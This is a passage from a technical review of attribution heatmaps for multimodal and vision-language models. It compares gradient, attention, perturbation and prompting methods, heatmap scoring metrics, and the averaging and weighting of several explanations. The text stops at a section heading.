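# Correcting image explanations of multimodal AI models by combining attribution methods and checking them against marked regions

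## Heatmaps, multimodal models and the two kinds of correction

A vision-language model takes an image and text together and returns text, or a score for how well the two match. For example, a radiologist can give the model a chest X-ray and a question about it and receive an answer in words. To show which parts of the image led to the answer, developers often add a heatmap, a coloured overlay whose bright areas are meant to mark those parts. An attribution method produces the numbers behind the overlay by scoring each part of the input for its influence on the model's output. Researchers also call the heatmap an attribution map or a saliency map.

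Single attribution methods are unreliable. Two of them can highlight different areas for the same answer, and either can highlight an area that had no influence on the answer. Researchers have proposed two corrections. The first, aggregation, combines the heatmaps of several methods, or several signals from one model, into one heatmap. The second uses marked regions, which are boxes or outlines that people draw around the part of an image relevant to a question. Developers can compare a heatmap with the marked region to judge it, and they can also use marked regions for calibration, which means setting an explanation's weights or thresholds by a test score or reference data.

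Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed studies from January 2020 to January 2024 on explaining models that combine several kinds of input. Most of the explanations relied on attention, a part of the model's own computation. These explanations often missed the interactions between image and text, and the reviewers found that researchers' methods for testing them were largely unsystematic.

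### From image to patches and tokens

Many vision-language models process the image with a vision transformer. This network cuts the image into square patches of equal size, flattens the pixels of each patch into a list of numbers, and converts the list into a fixed-length vector, called a token, that also encodes the patch's position. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches of $P \times P$ pixels gives $HW/P^2$ tokens. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tests MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 256 image tokens in a 16 by 16 grid, on chest X-rays. A heatmap over these tokens cannot be finer than the grid, so a small nodule may fill only part of one cell.

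Words and pieces of words become tokens too. Tokens exchange information through attention. Each token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and each token $j$ that it can draw on has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The attention weight

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

sets how much of $v_j$ flows into token $i$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for one token $i$ add up to 1. A layer runs several of these computations side by side, called heads, and a model stacks many layers.

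Multimodal models differ in where they bring image and text together. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that CLIP encodes the image and the text separately and compares the two vectors. Other models use cross-attention, in which the text tokens typically supply the queries and the image tokens supply the keys and values. MedGemma attends over image and text tokens jointly and generates its answer token by token. In all these designs, tokens repeatedly exchange information, so by a late layer the vector for one patch also carries information from the rest of the image. A high score for that patch therefore need not mean that the pixels under it mattered.

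### Four families of attribution methods

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) sort attribution methods into four families, which use gradients, attention, perturbation or prompting. One of their templated test questions is "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?", where cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart. Suppose the model answers yes, and let $f(x)$ be its score for "yes" on the X-ray $x$.

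A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number in the input or inside the model changes slightly. Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues used gradients in *Grad-CAM* (2016), a method for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters over the image, and each filter $k$ yields a feature map $F^k$ that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of $f$ over the $n$ positions of each map and uses the averages as weights:

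$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial f}{\partial F^k_p}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big).$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so only areas that contribute positively to "yes" remain. If filters that respond to the outline of the heart have large weights, the heart lights up on the map. The map is coarse because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels.

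A plain gradient can mislead when the score has levelled off. If the model is already almost certain of "yes", a slightly larger heart changes little, and the gradient at the heart is close to zero even though the answer depends on it. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan addressed this with integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their method starts from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, moves in a straight line to the real image and accumulates the gradients on the way:

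$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da.$$

The scores of all pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the X-ray and 0.1 for the black image, the pixel scores sum to 0.8. Completeness does not guarantee that each pixel receives the right share. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is close to zero for every dark pixel, so the air-filled lungs, which are dark on an X-ray, tend to score low even if the model used them. Several theorems identify integrated gradients as the only method with a given list of properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each theorem fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

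Attention methods read the weights $A_{ij}$ directly. The simplest heatmap, raw attention, takes the weights from the last text token $t$ to each image token $j$ and averages them over $M$ combinations of layer $l$ and head $h$:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l,h} A^{(l,h)}_{tj}.$$

This ignores the residual connections, which carry each token's previous vector forward past the attention step. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema therefore proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Rollout averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $\bar{A}^{(l)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

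$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac12 \bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}.$$

Neither formula contains $f$. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates how much each token contributes regardless of which class has the highest score, so it cannot separate evidence for cardiomegaly from evidence against it. In the experiments of *AtMan* (2023) with models that generate text, rollout also produced large artefacts at the last two image patches, perhaps because each token in such a model can draw only on the tokens before it.

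Perturbation methods change the image and measure the effect. An occlusion test hides one patch $p$ at a time:

$$\delta_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ hidden}).$$

A large positive $\delta_p$ means that hiding the patch lowered the score for "yes". Sadanandan and Behzadan ran MedGemma 256 times per X-ray, once for each patch. Occlusion comes closest to a direct experiment on the model, but it has two weaknesses. The hidden patch must be filled with something, such as grey or black, and an X-ray with a grey square is unlike anything in ordinary clinical data. Occlusion also underrates duplicated evidence. If either the left or the right border of the heart would be enough for "yes", hiding only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

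RISE, which Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018), hides many patches at once in random combinations. With $N$ random masks $m_n$, where $m_n(p)$ is 1 if patch $p$ stays visible and 0 if not, and with $\pi$ as the chance that a patch stays visible, the score is

$$s_p = \frac{1}{N\pi}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot m_n)\, m_n(p).$$

A patch scores high if the model tended to answer "yes" when that patch was visible. Because the masks are random, using only a few of them gives a noisy map. Xiong and colleagues used 64 masks per image, each of which blacked out half the patches.

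The fourth family of methods prompts the model to point to its evidence. Xiong and colleagues told the model to "Identify the local evidence in the image that supports the answer" and to return the coordinates of boxes. The model generates a box $b$ from $p(b \mid x, q, y, r)$, where $q$ is the question, $y$ the first answer and $r$ the instruction to point. In a variant, the model names regions in words, and a separate program for outlining medical structures draws them. Prompting requires no access to the model's internals. But the box is a second output, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the computation that produced the answer. A model that has learned where hearts usually lie can return a sensible box around the heart even if it based its answer on something else.

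The families also differ in speed. Xiong and colleagues timed raw attention at 0.42 seconds per question, Grad-CAM at 0.53, prompting at 1.09, RISE at 2.49, occlusion at 2.64 and integrated gradients at 7.60. Combining several methods takes at least as long as running the slowest of them.

### One name, many computations

Grad-CAM needs feature maps with a height, a width and channels. A vision transformer has tokens instead, so a programmer applying Grad-CAM to it must choose what to use in place of the feature maps. Wall and colleagues describe six candidate locations in each layer, including the tokens before attention, the attention weights and the layer's output. The programmer must also choose a layer and decide whether to use as weights the gradients of the patch tokens or those of an additional summary token that the classifier uses. For a standard model with 12 layers, these choices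 alone give $6 \times 12 \times 2 = 144$ heatmaps for one image and one answer, which is consistent with Wall and colleagues' count of well over 100.

Wall and colleagues computed these variants for a photograph of a terrier. Some maps covered the dog, some covered its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Several maps from the last layer were nearly blank because only the summary token passes from that layer to the classifier, so the gradients of the patch tokens vanish there. Cross-attention adds even more maps to choose from, since every word of the text can have its own.

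To see how authors report these choices, the team screened about 550 papers from open-access computer vision, machine learning and engineering outlets. They found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer, including 54 on vision-language models. Of the 175, 101 cited only the original paper or other methods for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that did, and those 26 relied on 13 distinct versions. The sample is limited by its search terms and outlets and does not cover the whole literature. When a paper says only that it "used Grad-CAM" on a transformer, readers usually cannot tell what was computed, and the authors may have chosen the version that looked best. The same problem arises when Grad-CAM is part of an aggregate.

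### The disagreement problem

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They rarely minded differences in the raw scores, which mean different things in different methods. They counted explanations as disagreeing when the most important features differed, came in a different order, or pushed the prediction in opposite directions.

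Krishna and colleagues turned these notions into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank correlation compares two complete rankings and ranges from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order, with 0 meaning no relation. When the team explained a convolutional image classifier's outputs for 1,449 photographs, the results depended heavily on the unit of comparison. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, two perturbation methods that fit a simple model to the classifier's outputs, reached 0.90 across larger image segments.

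The low figure probably overstates the practical problem, because pixel scores are noisy and people don't read heatmaps pixel by pixel. The high figure does not prove that the explanations are accurate, because LIME and KernelSHAP work in similar ways on the same segments and can make the same error. None of the models in the study combined images with text, so the numbers do not apply directly to vision-language models.

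In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations of a model that predicted criminal reoffending, and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons for a choice were the theory behind a method or its publication date (33%) and a better fit with the participant's intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven resolved them with a personal rule of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

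### Faithfulness and plausibility

People who choose the explanation that fits their intuition are selecting for plausibility, which is how well a heatmap matches what a person would consider relevant. Faithfulness is how well the heatmap shows what the model used. A heatmap can have either quality without the other. In an invented example, most of the training X-rays with enlarged hearts came from one cardiac hospital, whose scanners print a label in the corner of the image. The model has learned to answer "yes" when the label is present. A new patient at that hospital has an enlarged heart, and the model answers correctly.

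A faithful heatmap of this answer highlights the label in the corner of the image. It looks wrong to a radiologist, and a developer might discard the method that produced it. A plausible heatmap highlights the heart and creates confidence in a model that will miss enlarged hearts at any hospital without the label. Deciding between the heatmaps takes an occlusion test. If covering the label changes the answer and covering the heart does not, the heatmap that highlights the label is correct. Xiong and colleagues note more generally that a model may reach a correct answer through spurious cues outside the region that experts have marked.

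Petsiuk, Das and Saenko had already argued in *RISE* that measures that depend on human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation shows the true cause of a decision. Sadanandan and Behzadan set two conditions for a faithful heatmap in a vision-language model. The model must use the image, and the heatmap must highlight the regions that change the answer when they are covered. The first condition matters because such a model can answer from the wording of the question alone. No area of the image then deserves a high score, but most methods still produce a coloured map because software usually stretches the scores to fill the colour scale.

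### Scores for heatmaps

Most scores compare a heatmap with a marked region. For example, an image might have 16 patches, 4 of them marked, and a heatmap whose top 4 patches include 2 of the marked ones. Overlap, also called intersection over union or IoU, is the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Here they share 2 patches and together cover 6, so the IoU is 2/6, about 0.33. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the marked region, here 2/4. Recall is the share of the marked region that the heatmap highlights, also 2/4. The F1 score combines them as $2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, which gives 0.5.

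These scores need a threshold that turns a graded heatmap into a region. Xiong and colleagues kept the values above the 90th percentile of the non-zero scores, drew a box around each connected group and retained at most ten boxes. The threshold can matter more than the method. Let the marked patches in the example have scores of 0.30, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.03, two unmarked patches 0.15 and 0.12, and the other ten unmarked patches 0.027 each:

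| Patches highlighted | Marked patches among them | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Top 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| All 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Two other scores don't need a threshold. The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring point lies inside the marked region. The example is a hit, because the patch with 0.30 is marked. The share of heatmap mass inside the region is the sum of the marked patches' scores divided by the total, which is 0.46 here. An even heatmap would have a share of 0.25, since the marked region covers a quarter of the image. A share of 0.46 would mean much less if the region covered 40% of the image, so these scores should be compared with chance.

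All of them measure plausibility unless someone has verified that the model used the marked region. Insertion and deletion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed together with RISE, need no marked region. Deletion removes patches from the image in order of their scores, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the patches in the same order. With $S$ steps,

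$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(x \text{ without its top } s), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(\text{blank plus top } s).$$

A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Suppose the hospital label fills one of 16 patches, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the label and 0.1 without it. A heatmap that ranks the label first has a deletion score of 0.10 and an insertion score of 0.90. One that ranks the heart first and the label last has a deletion score of 0.85 and an insertion score of 0.15. The second heatmap would score higher on IoU with a radiologist's outline of the heart.

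According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion score is biased towards heatmaps that pick out small areas sharply, and the insertion score towards spread-out ones. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion begins with a black picture. Both scores share a weakness with the occlusion test, because part of any change in the model's output may come from the altered image looking strange.

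### What each correction assumes

Aggregation relies on the methods making different errors. If Grad-CAM puts too much weight on the left lung and occlusion puts too much on the right, averaging them reduces both errors. Averaging does not remove an error that several methods make in the same direction. Raw attention and rollout use the same attention weights, and occlusion and RISE can both fill masked regions with black, so methods in the same family are unlikely to make independent errors.

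Checking or calibrating a heatmap against a marked region assumes that the model used that region. If it did, a method that highlights a different area is wrong. But the model that answers from the hospital's label doesn't use the heart, so calibrating to the heart's outline would give the most weight to whichever method missed the label.

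## Averaging several heatmaps

The simplest way to combine heatmaps is to average them patch by patch. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explainability methods for neural networks stabilizes explanations*, proposed this for image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. They observed that different methods pick up different features. For example, Grad-CAM highlights broad areas, while guided backpropagation, which sends the gradient back through the network and discards negative values at each layer, highlights edges and fine detail. If a network recognises an object by both its overall shape and its texture, the average covers more of the evidence than either heatmap alone.

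Averaging should also reduce random noise. Rieger and Hansen gave every method the same weight because they did not know in advance which was better. They called the result AGG-Mean.

### Putting the heatmaps on one scale

Attribution methods score patches in different units. Occlusion returns a change in the model's output, while Grad-CAM returns a weighted sum of feature-map values with no fixed upper limit. If a developer averages the raw scores, the average mostly reflects the method with the largest numbers. Rieger and Hansen therefore kept only positive scores, capped each heatmap at its 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels could not dominate it, and divided it by its total so that its scores added up to 1. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a fairness measure for explanations, uses a version of this normalization that keeps negative scores.

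The choice of normalisation can change which patch has the highest average score. In this invented example, methods A and B score four patches. One average uses the raw scores, one uses scores divided by their total, and one uses min–max scaling, which sets each method's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1.

| Patch | Method A | Method B | Raw average | Average after dividing by the total | Average after min–max scaling |
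|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.1 | 40.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 2.60 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.6 | 5.30 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 2.55 | 0.075 | 0.00 |

The raw average looks almost the same as method A's heatmap. After normalisation both methods affect the average, but patch 1 scores highest under one scheme and patch 3 under the other.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, met this problem in a model that predicts loan defaults from 17 features. After min–max scaling, they averaged LIME's scores with those of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but the rank correlation across those eight was only 0.43 and not statistically significant. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng concluded that an average of two such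 rankings is an artefact of the normalisation. They suggested taking the intersection or union of the sets of top features instead.

### Why the average beats the typical method

The mathematical case for averaging rests on a short identity. For one patch, let $h_j$ be the normalised score from method $j$, $\bar h$ the mean of the $J$ methods' scores, and $y$ the patch's true importance, which the proof assumes to exist. Adding and subtracting $\bar h$ splits each method's error into two parts:

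$$h_j - y = (h_j - \bar h) + (\bar h - y).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(h_j - y)^2 = (h_j - \bar h)^2 + 2(h_j - \bar h)(\bar h - y) + (\bar h - y)^2.$$

The next step is to average over the methods. The deviations $h_j - \bar h$ add up to zero by the definition of a mean, and $\bar h - y$ is the same for every method, so the middle term disappears. Rearranging what remains gives

$$\underbrace{(\bar h - y)^2}_{\text{error of the average}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}(h_j - y)^2}_{\text{mean squared error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}(h_j - \bar h)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

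A variance cannot be negative, so the squared error of the average never exceeds the mean squared error of the methods. The two are equal only if all methods give the same score. Rieger and Hansen extend the result to complete heatmaps by summing over all pixels and averaging over images.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) credits the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who proved it in 1994 for averages of predictions, and notes that it fails for squared error if the predictions are combined differently. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that it also holds for weighted averages. But the identity covers only squared error, so it gives no guarantee for IoU, deletion or any other score not based on squared error.

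Suppose a patch has a true importance of 0.5. The table applies the identity to three possible sets of scores:

| Scores of the three methods | Average | Mean squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.097 | 0.007 | 0.090 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

Suppose the correct score is 0.5. If three methods give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their errors cancel and the average is exactly right. If they give 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, the average has a squared error of 0.04, which is smaller than the methods' mean squared error of 0.06 but worse than the first method, which was already correct. The identity implies only that averaging improves on the methods' mean squared error. The average can be better or worse than the best method, depending on how the errors offset each other.

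*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found a similar pattern for robustness, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It combined explanations from three models, and the combination was about as robust as the three were on average.

### Shared error

The scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are closer together than 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but their average is further from the true value because all three methods in the first set overrate the patch. Averaging removes the small differences between the methods but not this shared error. Someone who sees only the scores would probably trust the closer set more.

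Let each method's score be $h_j = y + b + e_j$, where $b$ is the shared error and $e_j$ is the method's own error. If the methods' own errors are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{J}.$$

Averaging 30 methods instead of 3 reduces the second term to a tenth of its size but leaves $b^2$ unchanged. We can't find $b$ by comparing the methods with each other, because all the methods share it and it cancels out of every difference $h_i - h_j$. Finding $b$ requires an outside reference, such as an occlusion test, or a radiologist's outline if the model is known to use the marked region.

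Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found an error shared by a group of methods for explaining image classifiers. These methods send a relevance score backwards through the network under modified rules instead of computing the ordinary gradient. They include guided backpropagation and most variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. Sixt and colleagues replaced the weights of the later layers with random numbers, which changes the network's answers and so should also change a faithful heatmap. Apart from DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image, the modified methods they tested produced heatmaps that depended little or not at all on the later layers.

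Several of the methods have this problem because they pass on only positive relevance. Each layer then multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix without negative entries. The product of many such matrices turns almost every starting vector into nearly a multiple of the same vector. The last layers, which distinguish the categories, can therefore change the brightness of the heatmap but hardly its shape. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one variant of LRP produced nearly identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". An average of several methods with this problem would look stable but would not explain why the network chose one category over the other.

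The same limit appears when researchers average explanations across models. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, studied importance scores for input variables, with blood proteins from the UK Biobank as one application. Averaging the scores of separately trained models reduces variance but leaves the bias that comes from each model's imperfect fit to the data. Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging the models' predictions first and then explaining the combined model. This helps a researcher who wants to learn about proteins, but not a radiologist who wants to know why one particular model gave its answer, because the combined model is a different model.

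### Lowering the score where methods disagree

Rieger and Hansen also tested variants that use the disagreement between methods. For patch $p$, let $\bar h_p$ be the mean score, $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation across methods and $c$ a constant. The main variant, which they first called AGG-Posterior and later AGG-Var, computes

$$v_p = \frac{\bar h_p}{\sigma_p + c}.$$

A patch on which the methods disagree has a large $\sigma_p$, so it gets a lower score. The constant prevents division by zero. Another variant, AGG-Clipped, left out the constant and divided by $\sigma_p$ only where the mean exceeded a threshold. Its heatmaps highlighted only a few pixels, probably because near-perfect agreement makes $\sigma_p$ tiny and the ratio very large.

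In the later version, Rieger and Hansen set $c$ to ten times the average standard deviation. AGG-Var then divides the score of a patch with average disagreement by 11 times the average standard deviation, and that of a patch with three times the average disagreement by 13 times. The greater disagreement lowers the second patch's score by only about 15% relative to the first, so AGG-Var with this setting is close to a plain average.

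A stronger penalty for disagreement would also be risky, because methods that agree can still be wrong. The scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, whose average is correct, have a standard deviation of 0.24, while 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, whose average is wrong, have a standard deviation of 0.08. The formula would therefore lower the correct average much more than the wrong one.

### Experiments with image classifiers

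Rieger and Hansen tested the averages on VGG19, Xception and Inception, three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They combined plain gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, but left out guided Grad-CAM, the product of two of these heatmaps, because including it would have counted the same information twice.

The main test was a variant of deletion that removes whole segments of similar neighbouring pixels. Rieger and Hansen ranked the segments by mean score and replaced them in that order with the dataset's average colour. They recorded the network's probability for the correct category once half of the image had been replaced. As with deletion, a lower value is better.

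| Network | Single methods | AGG-Mean | AGG-Posterior | AGG-Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Xception | 0.35–0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Inception | 0.19–0.25 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

AGG-Mean beat the best single method on all three networks, which the identity does not guarantee. The margins are small, between 0.01 and 0.05, with reported uncertainties of up to 0.02. The result suggests that the four methods' errors on these photographs differed enough for averaging to help this much. Rieger and Hansen used another test on small greyscale images of digits and clothing. It checks whether the drop in output after removing a group of pixels matches the sum of those pixels' scores. On this test, the average beat the best single method on digits and came close to it on clothing.

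The segment test also has weaknesses. According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), the result depends mostly on the highest-ranked segments, because the output has already fallen by the time the others are removed. The result also depends on the colour used to fill the removed segments. In *IROF*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) developed the test into a score that measures how far the output falls over the whole sequence of removals. On 40 images, they compared removal in the order given by a plain gradient heatmap with removal in random order. The heatmap order did significantly better when the fill was the dataset's average colour (p < 0.001), but not when it was black (p = 0.12).

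*IROF* also includes a baseline, an edge detector with no access to the network. On a network that classifies seven skin diseases, the edge detector scored 30.3, compared with 19.2 for random removal (higher is better). It beat integrated gradients (29.2) and plain gradients (25.7), but not SmoothGrad (35.3). A heatmap can therefore score fairly well just by following the outlines of objects. If several methods do this, their average will too, and its high score will be little evidence of what the network used.

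Rieger and Hansen also compared the heatmaps with areas that ten people had marked as important on 90 photographs. This measures plausibility. The table shows cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern:

| Network | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | AGG-Mean | SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
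| VGG19 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Averaging only the two best methods worked better than averaging all of them on every network, so adding a weak method can make the average worse. But Rieger and Hansen could identify the two best methods only because they had the human markings. Without such a reference, a developer has no safe way to choose which methods to average or how to weight them.

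None of these networks read text or answered questions. The identity also applies to vision-language models, because it doesn't depend on the network. But the measured gains may not carry over, since they depend on how the methods' errors relate to each other in a given model.

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, found that averages were harder to manipulate than single heatmaps, even when the attacker knew which methods were averaged. They tested this on 100 images and one network, VGG16. However, a heatmap that resists manipulation can still be inaccurate. Their average combined plain gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, and the last two may share the insensitivity to later layers that Sixt and colleagues found, depending on the variant of LRP.

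### Whether a true heatmap exists

The proof measures every method against a true importance $y$. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a reason to doubt that a single $y$ exists. They show that eight common methods all approximate the model $f$ near the image $x$ by a simple linear model $g$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big].$$

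Here $\xi$ is a random change to the image, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the changed image. The methods differ in $\ell$ and in the set of changes they use, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the pixels, integrated gradients scales the whole image up from the baseline, and occlusion removes one part at a time. Han and colleagues prove that no explanation is accurate in all neighbourhoods unless the model is as simple as $g$. The best explanation therefore depends on the neighbourhood. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, two of the four methods in the 2019 average, don't fit this framework.

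The earlier case of duplicated evidence, in which either border of the heart is enough for "yes", shows how two correct methods can disagree. Let $a$ and $b$ be the visibility of the two borders, from 0 to 1, and let $f = a + b - ab$. On the real X-ray both are fully visible, so $f = 1$, and occlusion gives each border a score of 0. Integrated gradients, starting from an image in which both are invisible, gives each border

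$$\int_0^1 (1 - t)\,dt = \tfrac12.$$

Occlusion correctly gives each border a score of 0, because the model can do without either one alone. Integrated gradients correctly divides the rise in the model's output from 0 to 1 between them, giving each 0.5. Averaging the raw scores gives 0.25 per border, which measures neither the effect of removing one border nor its share of the rise. Normalising the scores first doesn't help, because the occlusion scores add up to zero and can't be divided by their total.

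*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that heatmaps from the methods Sixt and colleagues criticised represent the information in the image that the network used, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for the importance of each input. If this is right, averaging them with occlusion heatmaps combines two different quantities.

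The identity holds for any value of $y$, so it does not show which value is correct. If the true importance in the earlier example were 0 instead of 0.5, the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would have a mean squared error of 0.31, and their average would have a squared error of 0.25. The average is closer than the typical method to every possible target, including a heatmap that highlights an irrelevant corner, so the inequality is no evidence that the average is close to the truth.

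Averaging is better justified when all the heatmaps estimate the same quantity, such as several RISE heatmaps of one answer, each made with different random masks. Here $y$ is well defined as the heatmap that RISE would produce with unlimited masks, and averaging more heatmaps brings the result closer to it.

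## Weighting the methods or letting them vote

A plain average gives every attribution method the same influence, even on an image where one of them fails. Later work has tried to improve on this. Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, changed the formula that combines each pixel's scores. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, computed new weights for every image. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, had the methods vote on which patches matter most.

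### Subtracting the disagreement

Bayesian optimisation is a technique for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. After a few trials it predicts a result and an uncertainty for every untried setting, and an acquisition function combines the two numbers to choose the next trial. Mahlau and Nolde applied acquisition functions to heatmaps. They replaced the predicted result with a pixel's mean score $\bar h_p$ and the uncertainty with the standard deviation $\sigma_p$ across methods. The simplest of these functions is the upper confidence bound:

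$$u_p = \bar h_p + \varepsilon\,\sigma_p.$$

In Bayesian optimisation $\varepsilon$ is positive, because an uncertain setting is worth trying. Mahlau and Nolde wanted pixels on which the methods agree, so they expected a negative value to work better. In their tests the insertion score peaked at $\varepsilon = -0.6$.

Rieger and Hansen had divided by the standard deviation across methods instead of subtracting it. Division works poorly with Mahlau and Nolde's scaling, which gives each heatmap a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Pixels below the mean then have negative scores, and dividing a negative score by a larger number moves it closer to zero, so disagreement raises the pixel's rank. Subtraction lowers the score of any pixel on which the methods disagree.

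The experiments combined seven methods, including SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE, to explain ResNet18, a convolutional network, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 pictures of German traffic signs. Mahlau and Nolde tuned each formula on ImageNet and used the same settings for the traffic signs. They left out the pointing game because it relies on boxes drawn by people and so doesn't measure the model's decision process well.

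| Combination | ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | Traffic signs insertion | Traffic signs deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.381 | 0.0296 | 0.674 | 0.0667 |
| Upper confidence bound, $\varepsilon = -0.5$ | 0.390 | 0.0298 | 0.680 | 0.0657 |
| Division by disagreement | 0.382 | 0.0296 | 0.674 | 0.0671 |
| Lower quartile | 0.371 | 0.0295 | 0.672 | 0.0675 |
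| Probability of improvement | 0.310 | 0.0304 | 0.631 | 0.0817 |

The upper confidence bound improved the insertion score by about 2% on ImageNet and 1% on traffic signs. These gains are small and reported without margins of error. Several more elaborate acquisition functions did worse than the average. Probability of improvement, for example, produces an almost binary map, which leaves many pixels nearly tied. This matters because the insertion and deletion scores depend only on pixel order.

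Mahlau and Nolde also added the methods one at a time, from best to worst. The fourth, fifth and seventh each lowered the insertion score of the average, but the score of the upper confidence bound fell less. Mahlau and Nolde still recommend combining all available methods, because finding the best subset for each application would be tedious.

### Choosing the weights by a score

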